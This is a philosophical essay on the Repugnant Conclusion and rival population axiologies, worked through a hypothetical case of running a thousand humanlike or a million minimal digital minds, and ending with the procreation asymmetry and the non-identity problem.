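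Parfit hoped to find a "Theory X" that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without other unacceptable results. In a 1989 paper on future generations, Yew-Kwang Ng argued that no such theory is possible, and Huemer describes Ng's argument as much like his own. Ng also described a theory on which extra lives are worth less as the population grows, but according to Huemer, Ng doesn't endorse it and prefers the total view.

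If every theory must either give up one of these principles or accept the conclusion, we have to compare the theories' drawbacks. The average view has a particularly serious one. Suppose a thousand minds exist at level 500. Adding one tormented mind at −100 would lower the average to about 499.4, while adding a thousand minimal minds at 1 would lower it to about 250.5, so the average view implies that adding the tormented mind is better.

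The average view doesn't always rank the humanlike minds above the minimal ones either. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argue that even the average view leads to similarly repugnant results when we add lives to a population we cannot affect. Suppose a billion lives already exist elsewhere, with an average welfare of zero. Adding the thousand humanlike minds would raise the average by about 0.0005, while adding the million minimal minds would raise it by about 0.001. An owner who cared only about average welfare should then fill her machine with minimal minds.

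### Adding welfare within lives and across them

Even if this argument fails, Huemer thinks we can reach the Repugnant Conclusion from the way benefits combine. Suppose watching a music video and eating a cucumber sandwich would each put Sue at a welfare level of 10 for five minutes, and neither would affect her enjoyment of the other. If she does both at once, she is at level 20 for five minutes. If she does one after the other, she is at level 10 for ten minutes. Huemer thinks the two options are equally good, so twice the duration makes up for half the intensity.

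Now suppose that Sue watches the video and then ceases to exist, and that Mary, who is just like her, comes into existence and eats the sandwich. Huemer thinks this is as good as before, since the two enjoy equal benefits for equal lengths of time. It should be no worse if Mary exists at the same time as Sue instead of after her. Two people at level 10 for five minutes are then at least as good as one person at level 20 for five minutes. These numbers aren't special, so doubling a population should always make up for halving its average welfare. If so, a large enough population at level 1 is better than a thousand minds at 500.

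Rachels would object to the first step, because he thinks no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer suspects that we cannot grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last. He suggests comparing one second of ecstasy with a thousand years of mild pleasure, which no longer seems inferior. That helps his case, but someone could reply that a second is too short to contain whatever makes fifty years of ecstasy so good.

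The conclusion would also fail if each new good life added less value than the last and their combined value could never pass some ceiling. Huemer questions why value would diminish this way. A hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a poor person because it buys the millionaire less welfare. But welfare is valuable in itself, so we can't use the same explanation for why a unit of it should be worth less when there is already a lot.

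He adds an argument from Richard Sikora, which also applies to the owner. Suppose each machine holds a million minimal minds at 1 and, because of a rare fault, one suffering mind at −10. Running one machine seems good overall. Suppose also that the total value of good lives can never exceed a billion, while the badness of bad lives has no limit. In 100 million machines, the suffering minds would total minus one billion, enough to cancel out the most that all the good minds could be worth. Running any more machines would then be bad overall, though each has the same million good lives and one bad one. The Saturation View avoids this by limiting the badness of suffering too, which is why it has the problem that extra suffering can count for very little.

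### Whether we can trust our reaction

None of this makes the Repugnant Conclusion feel right, and Huemer tries to explain why it would feel wrong even if it were true. One of his explanations is that we are bad at grasping large numbers. A billion happy years sound to most of us much like a million. We are also bad at adding up small things. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if we could fold it in half fifty times, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. So we may fail to see how much good there could be in enough barely good lives.

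Parfit agrees that we make such mistakes, for example in underestimating what natural selection can achieve over millions of years, but he denies that this is why we reject the Repugnant Conclusion. He says we believe that *no* number of barely good lives would be better than many excellent ones, and that we can understand this belief without picturing any particular number. He is right about that, but a mistake might still have led us to the belief. Huemer compares it with the common belief that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. Drawing on Alastair Norcross, he suggests that anyone who believes this should favour drastically lower speed limits, which would save lives and cause only inconvenience, yet hardly anyone favours them.

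The numbers in the owner's case are also small enough to grasp, so someone who sees that the minimal minds have twice the total welfare and still prefers the humanlike ones probably hasn't made an arithmetic mistake.

We may also be asking which population we would rather belong to. I would rather have an excellent life than a barely good one, but that preference ignores all the people who exist only in the larger population. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defended the conclusion in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), proposes a fairer question. As Huemer reports it, we should compare a certainty of living in Z with a small chance of living in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist. With the owner's figures, we would choose between a certain life at 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a life at 500. The certain life has twice the expected welfare, but I suspect that many people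 would be undecided and some would gamble.

Another explanation is that we picture barely good lives as worse than they are. Huemer thinks we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. Imagining a life of nothing but uniform mild pleasure doesn't avoid the problem, because we think how bored we would be, or that someone who felt nothing else must have something badly wrong with them. We then react to a supposedly good life as if it were a bad one.

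Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg go further and suggest that privileged people in rich countries typically have lives that are only barely worth living. If so, lives in Z might be much like theirs, and the Repugnant Conclusion would be much easier to accept. Huemer observes that some people find this suggestion much more plausible than others do. Even if true, it would do little to support the case for creating minimal minds, because their lives would be nothing like ours.

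Huemer also thinks that we favour people who already exist. Suppose Jon and Mary have two children and are considering a third, who would have a good life but make theirs slightly worse. If a friend advises them that it would be better not to have the child, we find that reasonable. They have the child, Sally, and everything goes as expected. Twenty years later, at dinner, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. We are appalled, though the friend is only repeating the earlier judgement. Huemer trusts this second reaction because by then we can sympathise with Sally. One could equally say that sympathy with the person in front of us distorts our judgement. Either way, the two reactions conflict, so at least one is unreliable.

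These explanations can weaken the evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion, but the case for it has to come from principles such as benign addition and transitivity.

### Insects instead of people

Defenders of the total view usually discuss human populations. Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (*Ethics, Policy & Environment*, 2023) extends the discussion to insects and AI systems. Sebo assumes classical utilitarianism, which combines hedonism and the total view with the claim in premise 6 that we must bring about the best outcome we can. He also assumes that insects and many other beings might be sentient, and that individuals with larger brains and longer lives tend to have more capacity for welfare.

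He starts with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure, and compares them with two million people who have 999,999 units each. Many of us would prefer the two million. We can keep doubling the population and taking one unit from everyone until each person has a single unit. The number of people would then be more than 300,000 digits long, although on the total view any population over a trillion at that level would be better than the original million.

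Sebo then replaces the enormous human population with ants. Utilitarianism implies that, other things being equal, we should bring about a large ant population rather than a small human one if the ants would feel more pleasure in total. He calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". He thinks the same reasoning could favour AI systems over insects, and that we could plausibly create many more happy minds by building large, solar-powered networks of artificial minds than by settling other planets with biological ones.

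Sebo considers which parts of utilitarianism one might give up. Without hedonism, we might deny that the welfare of humans and ants is comparable. Without the total view, we might deny that the outcome with the most pleasure is best. And if we need not maximise the good, we might not have to create the ants even if that outcome is best. Rejecting the total view would also block the argument for minimal minds at premise 4, and rejecting maximisation would block it at premise 6. But rejecting hedonism is not enough, because minds could also have desires or knowledge on a common scale, so the critic must also show that the scales differ.

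Sebo thinks it is better to accept the conclusion than to make any of these changes. He argues that every moral theory has some implications we find implausible. He also argues that we would expect to dislike this conclusion even if it were correct, because we are self-interested, biased towards our own species and the status quo, and insensitive to scale. He doesn't show in detail that the alternatives are worse, so this part of his case depends on arguments like Huemer's.

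He expects the conclusion to be less radical in practice. We know much better how to give good lives to humans than to insects, many of which have huge numbers of offspring that die young. Humanity also has to survive if anyone is to help other beings in the distant future, which is a reason to put people first for now. He thinks utilitarians should give weight to rights, virtues and relationships in practice, because high-stakes decisions based only on utilitarian calculations are likely to go wrong.

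Some of these reasons apply less to minimal minds. An engineer who understood such minds could choose what they felt, and they would not have thousands of doomed offspring unless someone programmed them to. The need for humanity to survive might only postpone the duty until people were secure. Sebo himself thinks the best future population will probably consist of either far more beings much smaller than us or far fewer beings much larger than us.

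In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical essay on three recent books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) also consider whether to accept the conclusion or reject the theory. They agree that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves a radically lower priority, given recent developments in animal science and computing. But they recognise that people might find this absurd enough to justify rejecting any principles that seem to require it.

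### A statement signed by 29 researchers

Population ethicists have long held that a good theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and others, including Ng, Tännsjö, Sebo, Greaves and MacAskill, argued against this requirement in a short joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021). They agree that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the conclusion's following from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They also agree that other features of a theory matter and may be decisive.

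The signatories do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is *desirable* in a theory. So MacAskill was not inconsistent when he later designed the Saturation View partly to avoid it.

They also disagree about why the three claims are true. Some distrust our intuitions for the reasons Huemer gives. Others think the proofs are good arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Still others doubt that the idea of a life barely worth living is clear enough for us to assess the conclusion at all. That would be a problem for the owner, since her calculation depends on where zero is.

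Another reason in the statement is that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice, because the enormous population might never be possible. This would be less reassuring if digital minds were cheap to run. In Shiller's highest scenario, computers could run more than 200 trillion minds by 2050, so someone might face a choice with the same structure as Parfit's.

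Some readers objected more to the statement's form than to its content. In the forum discussion *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for…* (2021), one commenter agreed with every claim but thought the paper would never have been published without so many distinguished names on it. Another saw "a problematic whiff of an appeal to authority" because the paper contained little argument. Spears, one of the signatories, replied that the paper takes a substantive position and that researchers in other fields often publish collective statements about method. A third reader thought it useful to learn that several leading moral philosophers would accept something most people find insane.

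The critics are right that a list of names is not an argument, and the paper mostly summarises existing arguments. But its first claim is modest and seems correct. If avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion means giving up benign addition, non-anti-egalitarianism or transitivity, we cannot dismiss premise 4 just by pointing to the conclusion. We can still count the conclusion's implausibility as evidence against the premise, and the paper leaves open how much weight to give that evidence.

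### Human lives and minimal lives

In some ways minimal minds make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept. Parfit described the lives in his drab version of Z as containing nothing bad and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. He later saw that people like us wouldn't have lives like that. Some would compose long poems in their heads or work on intellectual problems, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement, and their lives might be fairly good. Others would find such conditions worse than nothing. So he suggested imagining much simpler beings, whose lives are barely good because of their nature and not because they have been deprived. Minimal minds fit this description. If we objected to Z out of pity for people who lack nearly everything worth having, our objection should weaken when the beings in Z can't miss what they lack.

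A mind might also have a life that is good while it lasts but very short. Parfit thinks the conclusion would be much less repugnant if the people in Z lived for one happy day or one ecstatic hour, because their lives would still contain some of the best things in life. A minimal mind that ran briefly would resemble these people only if it could feel something much better than mild contentment, which is doubtful.

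In other ways minimal minds make the conclusion harder to accept. The move from A+ to Z is most appealing when everyone is human, because it seems unfair that a thousand people have so much and a million have so little. Few of us think it unfair that people have better lives than ants. If the million newcomers are minimal minds and the original thousand are humanlike, we may see no value in making them equal, and then only Z's higher total and average count in its favour. Someone could therefore accept Huemer's argument for human beings but reject it here, but she would have to explain why a gain of a million units matters less when simpler minds receive it.

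She can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by saying that simpler minds have a lower moral status, unless she gives their welfare zero weight. If a minimal mind's welfare has a tenth of the weight of a humanlike mind's, just over five million minimal minds are enough to outweigh the owner's thousand humanlike ones. Any lower weight above zero just increases the number needed.

Sebo also points out that the size of our minds is not special. Even if the best future contained a great many beings like us, a few much larger minds might regard it as we regard a planet of contented ants. If they refused to make room for us because our best lives were barely good by their standards, we would probably think they had overlooked how much our lives are worth to us.

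## Views on which barely good lives cannot outweigh better ones

Anyone who rejects premise 4 needs another way to rank populations. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, and most can rank the owner's thousand humanlike minds above her million minimal ones. But each has implications that are hard to accept, and some of those implications seem worse than the Repugnant Conclusion.

### The average view

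On the average view, the better outcome is the one in which those who ever exist have the higher average welfare:

Value = total welfare / N

If the owner's minds are the only ones that ever exist, the humanlike minds are better, because their average is 500 and the minimal minds' average is 1. Adding more minimal minds would not change this. If other minds ever exist, the verdict depends on them. Suppose a million people elsewhere have an average of 600. Running the humanlike minds would lower the overall average to about 599.9, so the owner should leave her machine idle.

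The average view's worst results involve suffering. Suppose the only mind in existence is in torment, with a welfare of −100. Adding a million minds at −99 would raise the average almost to −99, so on the average view it would improve the world. Yet it would do nothing for the original mind, and the million new minds would have lives far worse than nothing.

The average view can also favour adding torment to a happy world. In the earlier example, adding one tormented mind to a thousand excellent lives lowered the average less than adding a thousand minimal minds did. Eckersley (2019) points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that the lives compared with the tormented one can be almost as good as those that already exist. If the thousand excellent lives are at 500, adding 2,000 minds at 499 lowers the average to about 499.3, a slightly larger drop than the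 tormented mind caused. The view therefore implies that adding the tormented mind would be better.

### A level that a life must exceed

Critical-level views keep the sum but subtract a fixed amount, c, from the welfare of each life:

Value = the sum of (welfare − c) over all lives

The total view is the special case in which c is 0. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend a version with c above 0, so adding a life can make the world worse even if that life is good for the one who lives it.

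If the critical level is 2, each minimal mind contributes 1 − 2 = −1, and a million of them contribute −1,000,000. Each humanlike mind contributes 500 − 2 = 498, for a total of 498,000. The humanlike minds are therefore the best use of the machine, and leaving it idle is better than running the minimal minds. The humanlike minds rank above the minimal minds at any critical level above about 0.5, but running the minimal minds is worse than leaving the machine idle only at levels above 1.

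This blocks the original Repugnant Conclusion but still allows a similar one. With a critical level of 2, a million minds at 2.5 would score 500,000 and be better than the thousand at 500. Parfit thinks this weaker conclusion would be much less repugnant if, as the philosopher John Broome supposes, lives just above the critical level were reasonably good. That would require raising the level until the lives just above it were clearly worth having.

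But raising the critical level worsens another problem, the Sadistic Conclusion, which is that adding a life of suffering can be better than adding many lives that are good for those who live them. With a critical level of 2, adding one life at −50 changes the value of the world by −52, while adding a hundred lives at 1 changes it by −100. At a critical level of 100, even a life at 90 makes the world worse, and adding sixteen such lives (−160) is worse than adding one at −50 (−150).

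Parfit considers the name unfair, because people who accept the view would also regret the existence of the suffering person. But he cannot see how the view could be true. One could instead hold that lives between zero and the critical level add exactly no value. Parfit objects that it would then be no worse if people whose lives were close to reasonably good instead had lives barely worth living. He suggests calling this the Callous Conclusion.

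Perhaps different kinds of mind should have different critical levels. Cato and Ishida (2022) examine this idea for humans and insects in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, and we can apply their results to the owner's minds. If the level is 2 for humanlike minds and 0 for minimal ones, the minimal minds score 1,000,000 and are again better than the humanlike minds. If the level for minimal minds is above 0, some minimal minds with good lives make the world worse, and creating enough of them is worse than creating one humanlike mind in torment. Cato and Ishida prove that, as long as neither level is negative, avoiding one of these results means accepting the other. They lean towards accepting the second, called the sadistic conclusion.

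Cato and Ishida also question the usual reason for giving humans the higher critical level, which is that humans have greater mental capacities. By that reasoning, people with much lower capacities than ours would have a lower critical level. At some modest level of welfare, adding one of them would then improve the world, while adding one of us would make it worse. Cato and Ishida find this quite implausible. If greater capacities matter at all here, they should surely count in favour of a life.

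Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* raises an objection to any view with a single critical level, including the total view. Two long lives, full of highs and lows, could be identical except that one contains two more hangnails' worth of pain, which puts it just below the critical level while the other is just above. On such a view, enough lives just above the level would be better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough lives just below it would be worse than any population of awful ones. It is hard to believe that two hangnails could make such a difference.

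### Additions that are neither better nor worse

Many people think that creating a minimal mind would make the world neither better nor worse. But adding minds at different modest levels of welfare can't always leave the world exactly as good as before. If adding a mind at welfare level 1 left the world equally good, and so did adding one at level 3 instead, the two resulting worlds would be equally good, even though the second mind would clearly be better off.

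Critical-range views avoid this by allowing two outcomes to be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Broome, Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended views of this kind, though they interpret the relation differently. Instead of one critical level there is a range of them, and one population is at least as good as another if and only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 4, the owner's options score as follows:

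| Critical level | Idle | Minimal minds | Humanlike minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | −1,000,000 | 498,000 |
| 4 | 0 | −3,000,000 | 496,000 |

The humanlike minds are better than an idle machine because they score higher at every level. The minimal minds score higher than both alternatives at level 0 and lower than both at level 4, so they are incommensurable with both. This fits the idea that creating minimal minds is neither good nor bad, but it doesn't imply that the humanlike minds are better than the minimal ones.

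We could get that result by starting the range at 0.6 instead of 0. The humanlike minds would then score higher than the minimal ones at every level in the range, and the minimal minds would still be incommensurable with an idle machine. But a life at 0.5 would fall below the range, so adding it would make the world worse. Adding 507 such lives would be worse than adding one life at −50, so the Sadistic Conclusion would return.

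Even a range that starts at 0 has a serious problem, which Broome calls greedy neutrality. Adding lives that are supposed to make no difference can cancel out a great harm. Suppose the owner can power her machine only by diverting electricity from a hospital, whose patients would lose 900,000 units of welfare in total. If she runs the minimal minds, the value of the world rises by 100,000 at level 0 and falls by 3,900,000 at level 4. The critical-range view therefore implies that the result is not worse than leaving the hospital alone.

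Adding these lives can also cancel out good, an effect called greedy neutrality. Suppose one world has a thousand minds at 500 and a million minimal minds, and another has a thousand minds at −500. At level 4, the first world scores −2,504,000 and the second −504,000, so on these views the first isn't better. But if the minimal minds feel only mild pleasure, everyone in the first world has a good life and everyone in the second is in agony. Thornley shows that every critical-range view has an implication of this kind or its mirror image, in which lives of pure suffering cancel out something bad. Some defenders, including Rabinowicz, accept greedy neutrality.

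Thornley's alternative locates the incommensurability within lives. A child who must finish her Brussels sprouts to get dessert may find the bargain neither worth it nor not worth it, and removing one sprout need not settle the matter. There may be no exact rate at which pleasure makes up for pain. In the simplest version of Thornley's view, the value of a life is:

Value = a × happiness − (1 − a) × suffering

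Here *a* can be any number within some range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. One population is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much value for every *a* in that range. A life with 4 units of happiness and 3 of suffering is worth −0.2 when *a* is 0.4 and 1.2 when *a* is 0.6, so adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. A life with no happiness or suffering always has a value of 0 and can't cancel out anything.

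This is more plausible than a critical range, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to reject premise 4 in the owner's case. Suppose each minimal mind has 2 units of happiness and no suffering, while each humanlike mind has 1,100 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. When *a* is 0.5, their values are 1 and 500, as in the original table. When *a* is 0.4, the minimal minds total 800,000 and the humanlike minds 380,000. When *a* is 0.6, the totals are 1,200,000 and 620,000. The minimal minds have the higher total at every rate. If an engineer can remove all the pain from simple lives, that also removes the imprecision that might have kept a large number of them from outweighing better lives.

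### Haydn and the oyster

Lexical views reject premise 4 more directly. They hold that some goods are better than any amount of certain lesser ones, just as a dictionary lists every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B.

Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* discusses Roger Crisp's example of a soul waiting to be born. An angel offers the soul a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and die at 77. The other is an oyster's life, which consists only of mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but can last as long as the soul likes. Many of us think that each extra day would make the oyster's life better by the same amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

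We can represent a population's value with two numbers instead of one. Let *h* be the amount of higher goods in the population, such as love, autonomy and meaning, and let *l* be the amount of lower goods, such as bodily pleasure. Of two populations, the one with the higher *h* is better, and *l* matters only if they have the same *h*. Thornley calls this view Lexical Totalism.

Suppose each humanlike mind has some higher goods and the minimal minds have none. Then the thousand humanlike minds are better than any number of minimal minds. But a million minimal minds, at (0, 1,000,000), are still better than no minds, at (0, 0), so if the owner's machine could run only minimal minds, Lexical Totalism would favour filling it with them.

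If we count bodily pain as a lower bad, the view also has the unpleasant consequence that one more humanlike life with a single moment of love in it would outweigh any amount of pain in minds too simple to love. A defender could avoid this by counting severe pain as a higher bad, but would then have to say how severe a pain must be to outweigh any amount of milder pain.

Parfit came to accept a lexical view without precise numbers. He thinks that every life worth living is good in itself, that this goodness does not diminish as more such people exist, and that many excellent lives would still be better than any number of lives that are much less good. He rightly says that a single scale can't represent this view, because the value of the lesser lives would have to rise without limit and also stay below some limit. But the view itself is not contradictory, because it can be represented with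 two numbers, as in Lexical Totalism.

Parfit is concerned with the best things in life. A world where everyone has a very low level of wellbeing would have no art or science, no deep love or friendship, and no achievements. A minimal mind would presumably have none of these either. But Parfit's concern is with what lives contain, not how large minds are. If the owner's humanlike minds spent their lives half asleep in simulated baths, they would lack these things just as oysters do.

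### From humanlike minds to minimal ones in small steps

The main objection to lexical views is the spectrum argument, which Parfit calls the Continuum Argument. Suppose the owner begins with a thousand minds that use 1,000 units each, then considers minds that use 999 units, 998 units, and so on down to 1. Each mind is slightly simpler than the one before, and its life is slightly less good. At each step, it seems that enough additional minds would make up for the slight loss of quality. Since *better than* is transitive, it follows after 999 steps that some number of minimal minds would be better than the thousand humanlike ones.

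Parfit describes a similar series in nature, which runs from human beings through their ancestors to the earliest sentient animals, with pleasures like those of cows munching grass. In another series, each group of people stops developing at a slightly younger age, until the last group never develops beyond the mind of a newborn. A third version concerns a single life, in which we would do better at each step to accept a slightly lower quality of life in return for a much longer one, until we chose an immensely long life with only a baby's pleasures. Parfit thinks we should reject that conclusion, and most of us would.

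He answers the argument by appealing to the imprecision he finds in comparisons between careers, where two careers may not be exactly equal even though neither is better. He says that the larger of two neighbouring populations in the series is at most imprecisely equal in value to the smaller, and so is not better. Many such differences can add up, so the populations at the top of the series can be better than those at the bottom even if none is better than its neighbour.

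This makes the view consistent but hard to accept, since it implies that a billion minds at 499 would not be better than a thousand at 500. Parfit considers an even harder case. In one world, some people are at 101 and a million times as many are at 95. In another, all of them are at 99. If the first group has a thousand members, moving to the second world takes 2 units from each of them, gives 4 units to each of a billion others, and makes everyone equal. Parfit has to deny that this would be an improvement. He admits that the denial is not plausible in itself, but he thinks it is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who already doubts her reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion will probably find the denial more implausible.

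The other reply is that some step in the series is not small. Thornley suggests that the oyster might equal Haydn only if we gave it autonomy, the ability to love, or a life with meaning, and that no difference in these goods is slight. If so, no series of slight changes would lead from the oyster to Haydn.

### Where a break could fall

Placing the break between sentience and sapience would not stop the minimal minds from outweighing the humanlike ones, because both are sapient. If each minimal mind had 1 unit of higher goods and each humanlike mind had 500, the minimal minds would still have twice as much in total.

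A break in value at the threshold of sapience would help the argument for the duty. Without one, the total view seems to favour minds that feel pleasure but are too simple to be sapient, if these yield more welfare for the same resources. If sapience brings higher goods, one minimally sapient mind is better than any number of these simpler minds. But the simplest sapient mind can only just act for a reason, and it is very hard to believe that its doing so once is better than all the pleasure that any number of mice could ever feel.

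These views favour the humanlike minds only if the break falls somewhere between minimal and full sapience. It would have to depend on some good that minds on one side lack entirely. Love and autonomy are the natural candidates, but both seem to come in degrees. A child becomes attached to her parents long before she can love as an adult does, and she learns to make her own decisions over many years. If the owner adds capacity one unit at a time, a sharp break implies that at some point a single unit makes one mind better than any number of minds without it. We may not know where that point is, but it is hard to see what could make one unit so important.

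Cato and Ishida consider a break between species, where we compare the human parts of two populations first and count the insects only if the human parts are equally good. This avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic results for insects. They acknowledge the objection that it discriminates against other species, but reply that we need not draw such a line between humans and every other animal. Giving human lives absolute priority over whale lives may sound wrong, they say, even if it seems acceptable for insects.

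The gap between humans and insects looks wide partly because the creatures that once connected them are extinct. Digital minds might have no such gap, since an engineer could build one of every size from 1 unit to 1,000. A line based on mental capacity also would not separate humans from other animals. Human infants do not meet the usual criteria for sapience, so a child who died in infancy would fall on the same side of the line as a mouse.

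A lexical view is more credible if it draws the line by what lives contain rather than at a particular size of mind. We can understand the thought that no amount of drunken floating is as good as Haydn's music and friendships. But if friendship shades gradually into simpler attachments, defenders of a lexical view also need Parfit's appeal to imprecision, and must accept its drawback.

### Five conditions that no axiology meets

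Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, argues that the problem is general. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that a good theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Since some philosophers accept that conclusion, Arrhenius assumes only that a good theory must avoid something worse, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the view that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of awful lives, the awful lives together with enough barely good ones would be better than the excellent lives.

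The total view implies this too. The owner's thousand humanlike minds have a total welfare of 500,000. A thousand minds in torment at −500 each, together with 1,000,001 minimal minds, have a total of 500,001, so the total view ranks the second group higher.

Arrhenius's theorem is that no population axiology can meet all of these conditions, which apply when other things are equal:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.
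- General Non-Extreme Priority: if enough people have excellent lives instead of barely good ones, this can make up for one person's being slightly worse off.
- Non-Elitism: if one person loses slightly, and enough people who were worse off than her rise to her new level, the result is at least as good.
- Weak Non-Sadism: for some number of people at some negative level of welfare, adding any number of good lives would be at least as good as adding those people.
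- Weak Quality Addition: whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives would be at least as good as adding a certain number of awful lives along with any number of barely good ones.

Each condition seems modest, and the second and third allow only a slight loss to one person at a time. The conflict arises because we can apply them repeatedly. We can reduce excellent lives to barely good ones by repeating Non-Elitism, as long as enough people gain. We can also reduce one person's life from excellent to awful by repeating General Non-Extreme Priority, as long as enough others come to have excellent lives.

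The total view fails Weak Quality Addition. Critical-level views with a level above zero fail Weak Non-Sadism because, on these views, adding enough lives between zero and the critical level is worse than adding any given number of awful ones. The average view also fails Weak Non-Sadism, since adding enough barely good lives to a happy world can lower the average more than adding a few awful ones.

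A critical-range view that starts at zero satisfies neither Weak Non-Sadism nor Weak Quality Addition, but it leaves the populations incommensurable rather than reversing the rankings these conditions require. Eckersley explains that one such gap would not be enough, because the rankings required in proofs like this form a cycle, from one population through several others and back to the first. If all the rankings but one held, transitivity would imply the opposite of the remaining one. At least two of the rankings must therefore be left undecided.

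Lexical Totalism meets all five conditions. It can do so because it denies the theorem's assumption that a finite series of slight differences connects an excellent life with an awful one. Thornley argues that this does not avoid the problem for long, because our actions only ever make outcomes more or less probable. We can replace a slight loss to one person with a slightly higher *risk* of a large loss, and a slight increase in risk is a small step even if the possible loss is large. On Lexical Totalism, no amount of extra pleasure for minimal minds could make up for a one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance that a single humanlike mind would lose some of its higher goods. Thornley proves that no ranking of risky options can satisfy all the corresponding conditions, whether or not there are sharp breaks in welfare.

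So every way of ranking populations gives up something plausible. If we rejected the total view merely because it has an implication we find hard to accept, we would have to reject its rivals too. But the Sadistic Conclusion seems worse than the Repugnant Conclusion, because preferring one mind in agony to a hundred contented ones is harder to defend than preferring a million contented minds to a thousand excellent ones. This is a reason to prefer the total view to a critical-level view, but not to a lexical view, which avoids both conclusions. The choice between the total and lexical views depends on whether we find it harder to believe that there is a break in value between Haydn's life and the oyster's, or that an oyster's life could be long enough to be better than Haydn's.

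## Whether the good of a possible life is a reason to create it

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the owner might have no reason to start any mind for its own sake. Many people think this way about children. They would blame a couple for knowingly having a child whose life would be miserable, but not for deciding not to have a child who would have been happy.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that even utilitarians should accept both halves of this view. The slogan about making people happy comes from his 1973 paper, *Moral problems of population*. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the combination "the Asymmetry". As he states it, if someone's life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason not to conceive him, but if his life would be worth living, that is "no (or only a relatively weak)" reason to conceive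 him.

The words in brackets matter in the owner's case. Other considerations easily outweigh a weak reason to have a child, but the owner's machine is idle and her power is free, so nothing would outweigh even a weak reason to start a mind. Only the strict version, on which there is no reason at all, fully denies premise 5.

Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, distinguishes this claim about reasons from the claim that a miserable life makes the world worse but a happy one does not make it better. He also mentions a limited version of the claim about reasons, on which we lack a reason to create a happy life only if its happiness is below a certain level. On that version, the owner might have a reason to run humanlike minds at 500 but not minimal minds at 1.

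The asymmetry is not limited to human beings. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* uses "person" for any individual with significant moral status, whose welfare and rights can give us moral reasons. If minimal minds have that status, the owner must not start a million of them at welfare −1 but need not start a million at 1.

### What children cost their parents

The everyday explanation is that having children is a burden. Pregnancy and birth are hard on a woman's body and sometimes dangerous, and raising a child takes years of work and a lot of money. We don't think anyone may demand this of a couple for the sake of a child who doesn't exist. So there might be no duty to have happy children even if the good in their lives were a strong reason to have them. There would still be a duty not to have miserable ones, since that duty is usually much less demanding.

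A minimal mind does not grow inside the machine's owner, and she need not bring it up. If the burden on parents fully explained why people have no duty to have children, she would have no excuse for leaving the machine idle.

Many people would probably still say that she may. Perhaps they are right, and the asymmetry rests on something deeper than the burden. But having a child has always burdened somebody, so we may be applying a rule that makes sense for children to a case where it doesn't. Our reaction to the idle machine is therefore weak evidence until we find an explanation for the asymmetry that still applies when creating a mind burdens no one.

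Frick points out that we can't explain why the reason to benefit someone by creating her should be so much weaker, or absent, just by saying that it is generally worse to harm than to fail to benefit. We have strong reasons to benefit people who already exist, for example by saving their lives.

### Ann, Ben and the non-identity problem

We can test the deeper explanations on a small choice. The owner can start Ann, who would have a welfare of 1, or Ben, a different mind who would have a welfare of 5, or neither. She can't start both, and starting either one requires no sacrifice. Someone who accepts the asymmetry will say that she may start neither. But most people would say that if she starts one, it should be Ben.

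What Parfit called the non-identity problem makes it surprisingly hard to defend both judgements together. McMahan gives the example of a woman with a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceived now to be handicapped. If she waits, she will have a different child, since which child she has depends on when she conceives. If the handicapped child's life would still be worth living, that child could not complain that she should have waited, because waiting would not have given it a better life. Yet nearly everyone thinks she should wait.

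The same thing happens on a large scale. A major social policy changes when people conceive, so after several generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. Even if the policy greatly lowers everyone's quality of life, it isn't worse for any of them. The philosopher Thomas Schwartz concluded that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the further future. He assumed that moral requirements are always owed to someone, and McMahan would rather reject that assumption than accept the conclusion.

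### Nobody to complain

Narveson holds that for any duty we have, we must be able to say on whose account we have it. He asks whose happiness increases when a couple has a happy child. If the child affects nobody else, the neighbours are just as happy as before. The child is not happier either, since there was no earlier time when it was less happy.

Narveson thinks averages can mislead us here. He imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The king means that a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of Fervia. The average will go up, but no existing Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks that having a happy child increases the general happiness only in this fraudulent sense.

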